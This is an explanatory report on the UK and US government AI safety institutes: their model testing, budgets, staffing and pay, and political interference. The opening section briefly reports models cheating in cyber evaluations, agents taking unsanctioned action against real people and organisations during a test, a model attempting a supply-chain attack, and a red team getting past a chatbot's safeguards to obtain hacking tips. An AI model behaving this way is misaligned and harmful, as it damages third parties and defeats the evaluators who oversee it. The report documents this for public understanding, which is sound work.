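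In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. In 2024 it had needed about a month to publish results on models that were already publicly available. The institute may have had access to Mythos Preview before the announcement, so the testing may have taken longer than six days. The researchers found further improvement on standard hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Soon afterwards they reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations.

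In July the institute assessed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute and its American counterpart also jointly assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it was behind the leading closed American models.

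Some results raised doubts about testing itself. The institute found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Then, during a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute published only two blog posts between 23 July and that report, one of them about the incident. It may have slowed its testing to fix its own systems, or staff may just have been on holiday in August.

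By the autumn the institute's findings were reaching the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, directly. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute described this conclusion as highly uncertain, and also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

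### Access to unreleased models

Hiring good researchers did not guarantee that they would have unreleased models to test. On 28 May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called access to such models a "major concern" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. They praised the institute's "impressive and growing team" and its part in the international debate. They also wanted the next government to keep empowering the institute to recruit the staff it needed, Research Professional News reported.

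At Bletchley Park, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. But in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had done so, with its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given access to unreleased models. This doesn't contradict Hogarth's statement that testing had begun, since access from one company would have been enough. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned if the reports were accurate, and asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release and those it had been unable to get. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the press release for its report, the committee also called on the next government to name any developer that refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

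The reply came more than seven months later, after an election and a change of government. It was published on 10 January 2025 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to a law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers promised a law to put the institute on a statutory footing and said work on access agreements was continuing. Access had already improved by then. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 showed that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three companies Politico had named as withholding access, were now cooperating.

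There was less progress on the public list the committee wanted. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The department later reported access agreements with "the major frontier developers" without naming them. In another answer, the government claimed that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). It gave no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the tests achieve.

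A capable team helps to win access. Companies get free testing from people who are good at breaking their systems, and Davies told the New York Times that the companies fix the faults his team finds and report back. His red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Its spending on recruitment probably helped it get that access.

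But the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece that is otherwise favourable to the institute. They think its access is under threat. The additional £120 million can pay for more testers and longer tests, but it gives the institute no more right to see an unreleased model than it had in May 2024, when it had 30 researchers.

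## Why did the US institute have so little money?

Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million in each of its first three fiscal years, and no request for more has succeeded yet. The money came out of NIST's research budget while Congress was cutting NIST's funding. A loan brought the institute's funds to about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Trump administration asked for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. Congress hadn't decided on that request by the end of November 2026.

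| Fiscal year | Request | Appropriation for the institute | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, from four senators | Up to $10 million | None |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all of NIST's AI work | Up to $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2026 | $325 million less for NIST as a whole | Up to $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2027 | $27 million | Stopgap funding until 11 December 2026 | None |

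### A share of somebody else's budget

The institute's appropriation is part of NIST's Scientific and Technical Research and Services account, which also pays for the agency's laboratories. Congress specifies the institute's share in an explanatory statement, which accompanies the law and sets out how an agency should divide its money. The $10 million ceiling therefore doesn't increase NIST's total funding.

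In fiscal year 2024, the institute's first year, Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, according to a joint letter from 24 organisations published by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). NIST had to start a new institute while shrinking almost everything else. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the cut enlarged the agency's backlog of building repairs, and warns that NIST could end up choosing between the safety of its employees and its core research.

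NIST almost immediately asked for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal year 2025, in its budget request of 11 March 2024. The money was for all of NIST's AI work, not just the institute. In April 2024, more than 80 organisations signed a letter urging Congress to grant the request, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped to lead the effort. The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems the institute might test, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen.

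The Senate's appropriations committee backed NIST's budget request in full, while the House proposed $83.5 million less, as Robusto reports. The two chambers never settled the difference. Instead, in March 2025 Congress passed a stopgap law that extended the 2024 arrangements to the end of the fiscal year in September.

When a stopgap law (a continuing resolution) lasts a whole year, it repeats the previous year's decisions as well as its funding amounts. The institute kept its $10 million ceiling, NIST kept its cut, and the $47.7 million was dropped without a vote against it. NIST planned to spend $10.0 million of its base research funding on AI that year, which means it expected no new money for AI.

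In a May 2025 letter, Public Knowledge and its co-signatories, now including Anthropic, again asked for $47.7 million. They reused the old figure because NIST had not yet submitted a budget for fiscal year 2026, and the president's outline gave the agency a single line, which did not mention AI.

### A record budget that passed the institute by

The administration wanted to cut NIST by $325 million in fiscal year 2026. House appropriators instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The final agreement, in January 2026, gave NIST $1.85 billion, 60% more than the year before.

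Almost none of the increase reached NIST's own researchers. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, shows that $663 million of the total was for one-off projects, many of them construction, that members of Congress had picked. Excluding those projects, NIST's research account fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

The agreement required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and again allowed "up to $10,000,000" of work through the institute, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter. NIST therefore had at least $45 million for AI work outside the institute. The institute had little money partly because of how Congress and NIST divide AI funding, and some of the shortage would remain even if the total were larger.

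NIST's managers may have had some room to give the institute more money. The Institute for Progress estimates that the agency can redirect roughly 70% of its research account, and suggests moving money from the Information Technology Laboratory, whose AI work overlaps with the institute's. It also points to a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. But the "up to" wording makes a large transfer awkward, and moving money within NIST would reduce another laboratory's budget.

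### Borrowing from a technology fund

The institute's other source of money was a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. It came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the government created in 2017 to help civilian agencies replace outdated technology. The loan was for testing AI models and developing good practice so that federal agencies could adopt AI securely, which is a narrower purpose than the institute's. The Institute for Progress counts the loan in the institute's budget because this work overlaps with the institute's other work, which gives the figure of about $15 million for 2026.

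Counting the institute's loan as income overstates its budget. From February 2024 the fund required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and from May 2025 it favoured full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If the first rule applies to the loan, someone must repay at least $5 million. Full repayment would be $10 million, equal to one year's appropriation for the institute. In June 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment that the House Science Committee described as dealing with the "reimbursement of loans", and then withdrew it. Her proposal suggests at least some concern in Congress about who would pay.

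If the institute spent the loan on schedule, its funds fell by a third on 1 October 2026, from about $15 million to a rate of $10 million a year. At the time, the administration was asking Congress to nearly triple the institute's appropriation.

### What has Congress done with the $27 million request?

The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Of the increase, a separate $11 million is for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million is for researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models. NIST (2026) gave a total of $28 million in slides for its advisers, probably because it added the whole $17 million increase for AI, which includes about $1 million of routine adjustments.

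The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 53.8%, to $853.9 million. It would reduce quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million, so the money for AI would come with much larger cuts to neighbouring programmes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators on 21 April asking for more money for both NIST and the institute, but did not name a sum.

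The House Appropriations Committee later approved its bill by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The committee's summary of the bill, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists $1.3 billion for NIST and mentions investment in AI, but gives no amount for the institute. The bill gives NIST much more than the president requested, but the extra money is for local projects and a manufacturing programme. It provides $725.4 million for NIST's own research, $3.8 million less than the president requested, and an extra $16 million for the institute would have to come out of that amount.

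The Senate moved more slowly. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported that in late September Senate appropriators had not agreed on overall spending levels, and that lobbyists expected most of the work to wait until after the November elections. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* backed AI research at NIST among other priorities, but this was still a proposal. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said whether or when members would debate its bills.

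The government is now running on another stopgap, which President Trump signed on 2 September and which expires on 11 December. It broadly continues 2026 funding. At $10 million a year, the institute's share for the 72 days the stopgap covers is about $2 million, and it would be very hard to hire dozens of people on that basis.

Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a stopgap to let a specific programme grow. By late November, the White House had sent Congress its list for the next stopgap. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* highlights munitions, a battleship and the Golden Dome missile shield among the requests. Without an anomaly, the institute must wait for a full-year law, and another full-year stopgap would probably wipe out the increase, as the last one did in 2025.

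### An office without a law behind it

Congress usually establishes and funds a federal body through two kinds of law. An authorisation creates the body, sets its duties and often names a sum that Congress may later appropriate, but only an appropriation provides money. Congress can fund an office that it has never authorised, as it did with the institute, and can also authorise an office but give it little or no money.

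The institute has no authorising law. The Commerce Department set it up two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, so a later administration can change or close it without asking Congress. The Trump administration kept the institute, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and turned its mandate towards national security and foreign AI. A year later, another executive order assigned classified cyber benchmarking to the Treasury and two security agencies. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had also told the institute to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to let it continue and called its experts a "trusted resource" (Budd, 2026).

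By November the institute had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some observers thought the closer connection to the president might bring more money, but critics feared the institute would lose its independence.

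The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), from the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, has advanced further than any other attempt to give the institute a legal basis. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the president had requested two months earlier.

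Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody yet knew how much the institute needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Even the institute's supporters therefore accepted the low number, partly to get the bill through.

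The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would expire five years after enactment, so it would not make the institute permanent. It would give the director no power to regulate and let the institute hire at most 15 experts at specially set salaries. Publishing evaluations would be optional, so the bill would not have prevented the reported order to stop publishing. It would require the Commerce Secretary to report the institute's budget to Congress every year.

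Obernolte has also drafted a much broader AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It includes the institute but would also override many state AI laws, which is likely to make it harder to pass than a bill on a small office at NIST.

### What would an adequate budget be?

Two think tanks have estimated what the US institute should cost. In May 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that a "limited" version would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. It started with the tasks that the administration had given the US institute, estimated the staff needed for each, and multiplied by the full cost of about $350,000 per technical employee.

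At that price, $10 million pays for 28 people. The think tank also allows for other overheads, outside contracts and computing, which raise the cost to about $454,000 a person, so $10 million pays for only 22.

| Annual budget | Staff at $350,000 each | Staff at $454,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | 42 | 33 |
| $27 million | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | 240 | 184 |

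The administration's request pairs the $16 million increase with 34 new posts for AI work, or about $472,000 per post, though some of the posts may be elsewhere in NIST. The government has no obvious reason to match a think tank's assumptions, and the two estimates are close enough to make the cost per person believable.

The number of people is much more debatable. In the $84 million version, the biggest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Another $13.7 million is for monitoring AI and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government. The other $32 million covers support staff, overheads, contracts and computing.

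These tasks come largely from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which makes non-binding recommendations to agencies. Doing all the tasks would cost $84 million, and Congress has never voted for them. The limited version would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the administration requested, and would still include basic tests for the most serious risks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger expansion of the institute than the Institute for Progress does, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Security explains much of the difference in cost. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and a government that holds a company's weights has to protect them from foreign spies.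 The federation therefore wants a computing facility cut off from outside networks. The Institute for Progress allows less than $6 million a year for computing, even in the larger version of its plan.

Both organisations campaign for a larger budget. The federation helped lead the 2024 funding letter, and the Institute for Progress signed the 2026 letter. The Institute for Progress also took advice from organisations that evaluate AI, which are unlikely to think that governments do too much evaluation. The two organisations' estimates are a good guide to what a given programme would cost, but a weaker guide to how large it should be.

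### The case for a small centre

The institute could not quickly use $84 million, which is the best argument for keeping it small. If it started the year with the 22 people that $10 million supports and hired evenly until it had 184, its average headcount would be 103 and it would spend about $47 million, leaving $37 million unused. Even that would require recruiting more than 13 people a month, several times as fast as the UK institute added technical staff, and an office with no permanent director would struggle to do so. This is a good reason to increase the budget in steps, of which $27 million would already be a large one, but it doesn't justify staying at $10 million.

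Other organisations can also do some of the work, which reduces what the US institute needs. Companies test their own models, although this is a poor substitute for outside testing. The Institute for Progress assigns few staff to measuring general abilities because it thinks industry already does this well. It expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help with tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and outside researchers to do much of the work on hidden backdoors. The security agencies now have their classified benchmarks.

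The think tank also argues that a good set of tests can last for many years, so the institute could build them once and then move its engineers to other work. This seems optimistic, because the UK institute had to make its tests much harder within two years as models improved, and an American team would be testing the same models.

A small team can still produce useful work. The Federation of American Scientists calls the institute's funding "precarious" but says its evaluations have been consistently rigorous. On 1 May 2026 the institute, whose budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. Publishing costs little, and a few careful comparisons like this may be worth more to the public than a long programme of secret tests.

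More money also buys less if the institute can't use its findings. It relies on voluntary agreements to test companies' unreleased models, and H.R. 9363 would not change that. If officials also keep the results private, an $84 million budget would mostly improve what the government knows, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the extra $74 million had made AI systems safer.

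## Where did hiring at the US institute stall?

Hiring at the US institute probably stalled in early 2025, when its director left, the new administration threatened to dismiss its recent recruits and a government-wide freeze paused hiring at many agencies. In 2026, the White House removed one director and the next resigned within three months. The institute seems to have lost few researchers, possibly none, to the mass dismissals that critics expected to destroy it. Political control over its leaders and publications has probably done more damage than the dismissals.

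### The first appointments

The institute had no director for its first 98 days. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo introduced Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer on 7 February 2024, according to law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Kelly came from the White House, where she had worked on President Biden's AI executive order. Congress first funded the institute a month after the announcement.

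Raimondo announced five more leaders in April, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and, before that, run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Adam Russell came from the University of Southern California and Rob Reich, a political scientist, from Stanford. Mara Quintero Campbell and Mark Latonero moved from other government jobs to run operations and international work. The institute had seven named leaders within six months, but most were not there to build tests. The UK institute already had 23 technical researchers in February.

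Christiano's reputation probably helped the institute recruit. He was one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Kelly mentioned this at a think tank event on 31 July 2024 and said the institute was recruiting top researchers from MIT and Stanford (CSIS transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She also described a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advised the institute. Their employees gave it free expertise but were not its staff.

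### How many people did it employ?

There is no reliable public staff count for the end of 2024 or for 2026. The announcements name leaders but don't give staff totals, so the best available guide to the institute's size is how many people it could afford.

| Date | Public information about staff | Staff the budget could support |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | 2 leaders | No appropriation yet |
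| April 2024 | 7 leaders | 22 to 28 |
| End of 2024 | No count | 22 to 28, or 33 to 42 with the federal loan |
| July 2026 | No count | 33 to 42 |
| November 2026 | No count | 22 to 28 |

The ranges assume that each person costs $350,000 to $454,000, based on the Institute for Progress's figures. These ranges are rough upper limits, and the US institute could have exceeded them by hiring cheaper staff or borrowing people from elsewhere in NIST.

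Even without political trouble, the US institute would have reached its ceiling of 28 staff fairly soon. At the UK institute's pace of two or three recruits a month, it would have taken nine to 13 months to grow from two people to that ceiling, reaching it between late 2024 and spring 2025. Its appropriation then stayed flat, so it is hard to tell how much of the later stall came from politics and how much from a lack of money for more posts.

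### Why recent recruits were exposed

New federal employees are on probation, typically for their first year, and an agency can dismiss them fairly easily during that time. Afterwards it generally has to give reasons and notice, and the employee can appeal. An administration that wants to cut staff quickly therefore tends to start with the newest people, regardless of what they work on.

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. Lawfare put the planned total at 497, about 15% of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. The share at risk was much higher at the institute. Anyone who had joined after 19 February 2024 was still in their first year, and by that date Raimondo had named only Kelly and Tabassi. Almost everyone the institute had recruited from outside government was therefore at risk, though people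 who had transferred from other federal jobs may already have completed their probation.

An office that hired everyone within the past year has its whole staff on probation, while an agency whose employees stay ten years on average has about a tenth of its staff in their first year. Faster hiring in 2024 would have given the institute more researchers but also put more of them at risk in February 2025.

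The same risk would return with a larger budget. If Congress approved the $27 million request and the institute grew from 33 people to 59 within a year, 44% of its staff would be new. Spreading the hiring over several years would reduce the risk but slow the work the institute was hiring for.

The federal hiring freeze also threatened to shrink the institute gradually by preventing it from replacing staff who left. If four people left a team of 25 and could not be replaced, the team would shrink by 16% without any dismissals. This effect is uncertain because the institute may have received exemptions. The freeze also disrupted a wider recruitment drive. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration had hired 250 AI specialists across government by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025.

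### How many people did NIST dismiss?

On 3 March 2025, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number it had planned. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act programme, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of those dismissed were technical staff.

That leaves at most 31 people from the rest of NIST. Axios gave no separate figure for the institute, but it was a small part of the agency, so only some of the 31 can have worked there. If, for example, 400 of NIST's probationary employees worked outside the CHIPS offices, 25 of them at the institute, and NIST had picked the 31 at random, the institute would have lost about two people. Since NIST spared technical staff, the institute most likely lost no researchers.

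The cuts at the CHIPS offices, which were also new, were much closer to what critics had feared for the institute. A dismissed employee said that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had lost their jobs, almost all of them probationary, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). This is one person's estimate, but it fits the pattern of cuts falling hardest on a young organisation.

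It is unclear why NIST kept its technical staff. A federal court in California had recently ruled that OPM, the government's personnel agency, could not order other agencies to dismiss people, and OPM had changed its guidance to say it wasn't requiring dismissals. This probably gave NIST and the Commerce Department more discretion. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

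Even so, the threat probably did some harm. Researchers who can easily find work in industry have little reason to wait to find out whether they are on a list. Kelly had already left on 5 February, almost exactly a year after her appointment. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear at the time. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year. Neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent director to reassure staff or applicants when the threat came.

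### Two directors in four months

The institute was publicly looking for staff again by March 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that it was expanding and had invited AI experts interested in working there to come forward. NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), a staff page created in June, lists Casabianca as a research scientist on the institute's Applied Systems team. The page suggests that the institute still had specialised research teams, though it does not prove that she was a new hire.

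The top post was harder to fill. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director as well, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

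Burns's removal could have made it harder to recruit for other posts too. Few people have experience of testing the most advanced AI models, and many of them got it at a handful of companies. Christiano's experience at OpenAI helped make him a valuable hire in 2024, but two years later Burns apparently lost his job because he had worked at Anthropic. An applicant with a similar background would now have to consider whether the administration might fall out with a former employer.

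It was also unclear who was in charge. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the institute with him. By October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would take senior people away from a very small team.

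Kratsios acknowledged that the institute struggled to recruit. At a House hearing in July, he said it needed more resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short terms would suit researchers who don't want a government career, but the institute would constantly need replacements, and many of its staff would always be in their first year.

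### From AI safety to competition with China

In July 2024 Kelly said the institute's mission was to advance the science of AI safety. Its staff were to test models before release, write guidance for developers, and do research on questions such as why models behave as they do and which safeguards work best. She wanted each kind of work to inform the others.

Before the institute was renamed, its managers reportedly told staff to give priority to "America First" work, including tools to expand the country's global position in AI, and to reducing ideological bias in AI systems. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* attributes this to a Wired report from early 2025.

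Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. He told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence and hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he also wanted it to oppose other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

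By March 2026 the institute had five focus areas, which NIST (2026) set out in slides for its advisers:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- making other countries more receptive to American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping users deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The first two are closer to trade promotion than to safety research. A policy analyst or economist could do much of that work, so the change affected both the institute's work and the kind of people it needed.

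The practical change for engineers was probably smaller. Kelly's team had also planned to test, through voluntary agreements, whether AI models could help with cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Someone who built cyber tests in 2024 could have kept doing much the same work under the new mission. A researcher interested in misleading AI-generated images, which Kelly had made part of the guidance work, would have found less to do. The current mission list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, doesn't mention such images.

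### What the small team produced

The institute's main outputs came at irregular intervals, with a long gap in 2025.

| Date | Output |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Draft guidance on preventing misuse of advanced models |
| August 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing before release |
| November and December 2024 | Joint tests with the UK institute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models |
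| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May 2026 | Announcement of work with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| Summer 2026 | Assessments of GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, Kimi K3 |

The draft guidance came less than five months after Congress provided any money. It listed seven objectives and 21 recommended practices to help developers prevent deliberate misuse of their models, such as for cyber attacks. The institute gave the public 45 days to comment. Writing guidance suits a new office because the work takes a few experts and no access to unreleased models.

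The US institute gained access to those models through the August agreements, ten months after its launch. Joint tests with the UK institute followed within four months, so it published results on unreleased models at the same time as a British team that was probably larger and had started earlier. Sharing the work probably helped a great deal.

More than nine months passed between the report on o1 and the first DeepSeek evaluation, the clearest sign that the events of early 2025 slowed the institute down. The dismissals and the freeze can't explain the whole gap, because staff may have spent some of those months on confidential tests, and any new administration would have taken time to settle its priorities.

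The pace recovered in 2026. According to NIST, besides evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, the institute signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and another with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI for government use. By July it was working with five major developers, up from two in 2024. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists them as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

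Both of the institute's joint reports from 2024 covered American models, while the four models or model families in its main public evaluations since then are all Chinese. This fits the new mission and is also practical, because the models are open-weight and the institute can test them without any company's permission. But the public now learns little from the institute about the American models that most Americans use.

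### Was the institute crippled?

Predictions in February 2025 that the institute was finished were wrong, or at least premature. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave it "gutted", and Meyer thought it was "effectively done for". Both were writing before NIST had dismissed anybody, when almost seven times as many dismissals were expected as eventually happened. The institute evaluated DeepSeek's models seven months later and signed up three more developers the following year, which it could hardly have done if it had been crippled.

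The case that the institute has been weakened is stronger for 2026. In June, administration officials including Cairncross told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order. White House officials also had it take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. The institute continued to test models internally.

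The White House also left the institute out of new security work. A national security memo on AI threats named security officials but not the institute. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, in July, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the institute. The institute had tested models' cyber abilities for longer than almost anyone else in the civilian government, so its exclusion reflects its standing more than its skills.

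The institute still published two model assessments after the ban on publishing began. One covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after reports of the ban. The other covered Kimi K3. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models because the administration has an interest in publicising their weaknesses. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the institute had stopped publishing its research by November. It also mentions staff departures but gives no number.

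The restrictions probably also make hiring harder, because researchers build their reputations on published work. In 2024 the institute could promise recruits influence over national guidance, access to unreleased models and a public record of the results. It can still offer the access, but recruits can no longer count on publishing what they find.

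## Did pay and hiring rules hold recruitment back?

Both institutes probably missed out on some senior researchers because of low pay, but the UK institute still built a large team. The British government let it pay technical staff far more than most civil servants and, from 2024, fill some well-paid posts without open competition. The US institute could legally pay above the normal federal ceiling, but it couldn't fund this for many people.

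### What the UK institute could offer

The UK institute's first job adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack, a technology news site. By September 2026 the institute was offering most researchers and engineers on its red team £65,000 to £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's job advert *Misuse Red Team*.

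The institute reaches these sums by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 almost doubles the base salary of £74,605. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. These posts are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists.

But this exemption has its own ceiling, which has barely moved. The top package was already £145,000 in 2025, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance, according to the AI Security Institute's advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. By September 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so someone at the top level got a larger pension contribution but no rise in pay. The institute can go higher for its leaders. In another 2025 advert, *Research Director*, it offered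 to consider a salary above the usual range.

AI companies pay far more than the institute. Many of its staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to a New York Times article that The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, republished in May 2026. The article converts £145,000 to about $195,000, so someone leaving a $2 million package for that salary would take a pay cut of about 90%.

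Recruits may also have to give up shares. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. In December 2023, Sarah Munby, then the department's top official, told MPs that Hogarth would sell his holdings at the value they had when he was appointed (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The department used a similar process for other recruits, adjusted to each person's role.

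The institute's pay looks much more generous beside that of other research bodies. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for a research engineer in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,241. It offered £70,179 to £85,000 for a team lead.

| Employer and post | Year | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, first adverts | 2023 | £85,000 to £135,000 |
| UK institute, red team | 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
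| Alan Turing Institute, research engineer | 2026 | £45,505 to £51,241 |
| Alan Turing Institute, team lead | 2026 | £70,179 to £85,000 |
| US government, top of the standard scale in Washington | 2025 | $195,200 |
| AI companies, packages that UK recruits gave up | By 2026 | Millions of dollars |

This comparison leaves out nonprofits that specialise in testing AI models, such as METR in California. They compete for the same people and may well pay more than the Turing Institute.

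### The American ceiling and the ways around it

The US government's standard pay scale, the General Schedule, pays more in expensive cities. Its highest salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, at the top step of grade GS-15, and the Institute for Progress used that figure in its cost estimates. The usual maximum for a technical expert was therefore almost the same in the two countries.

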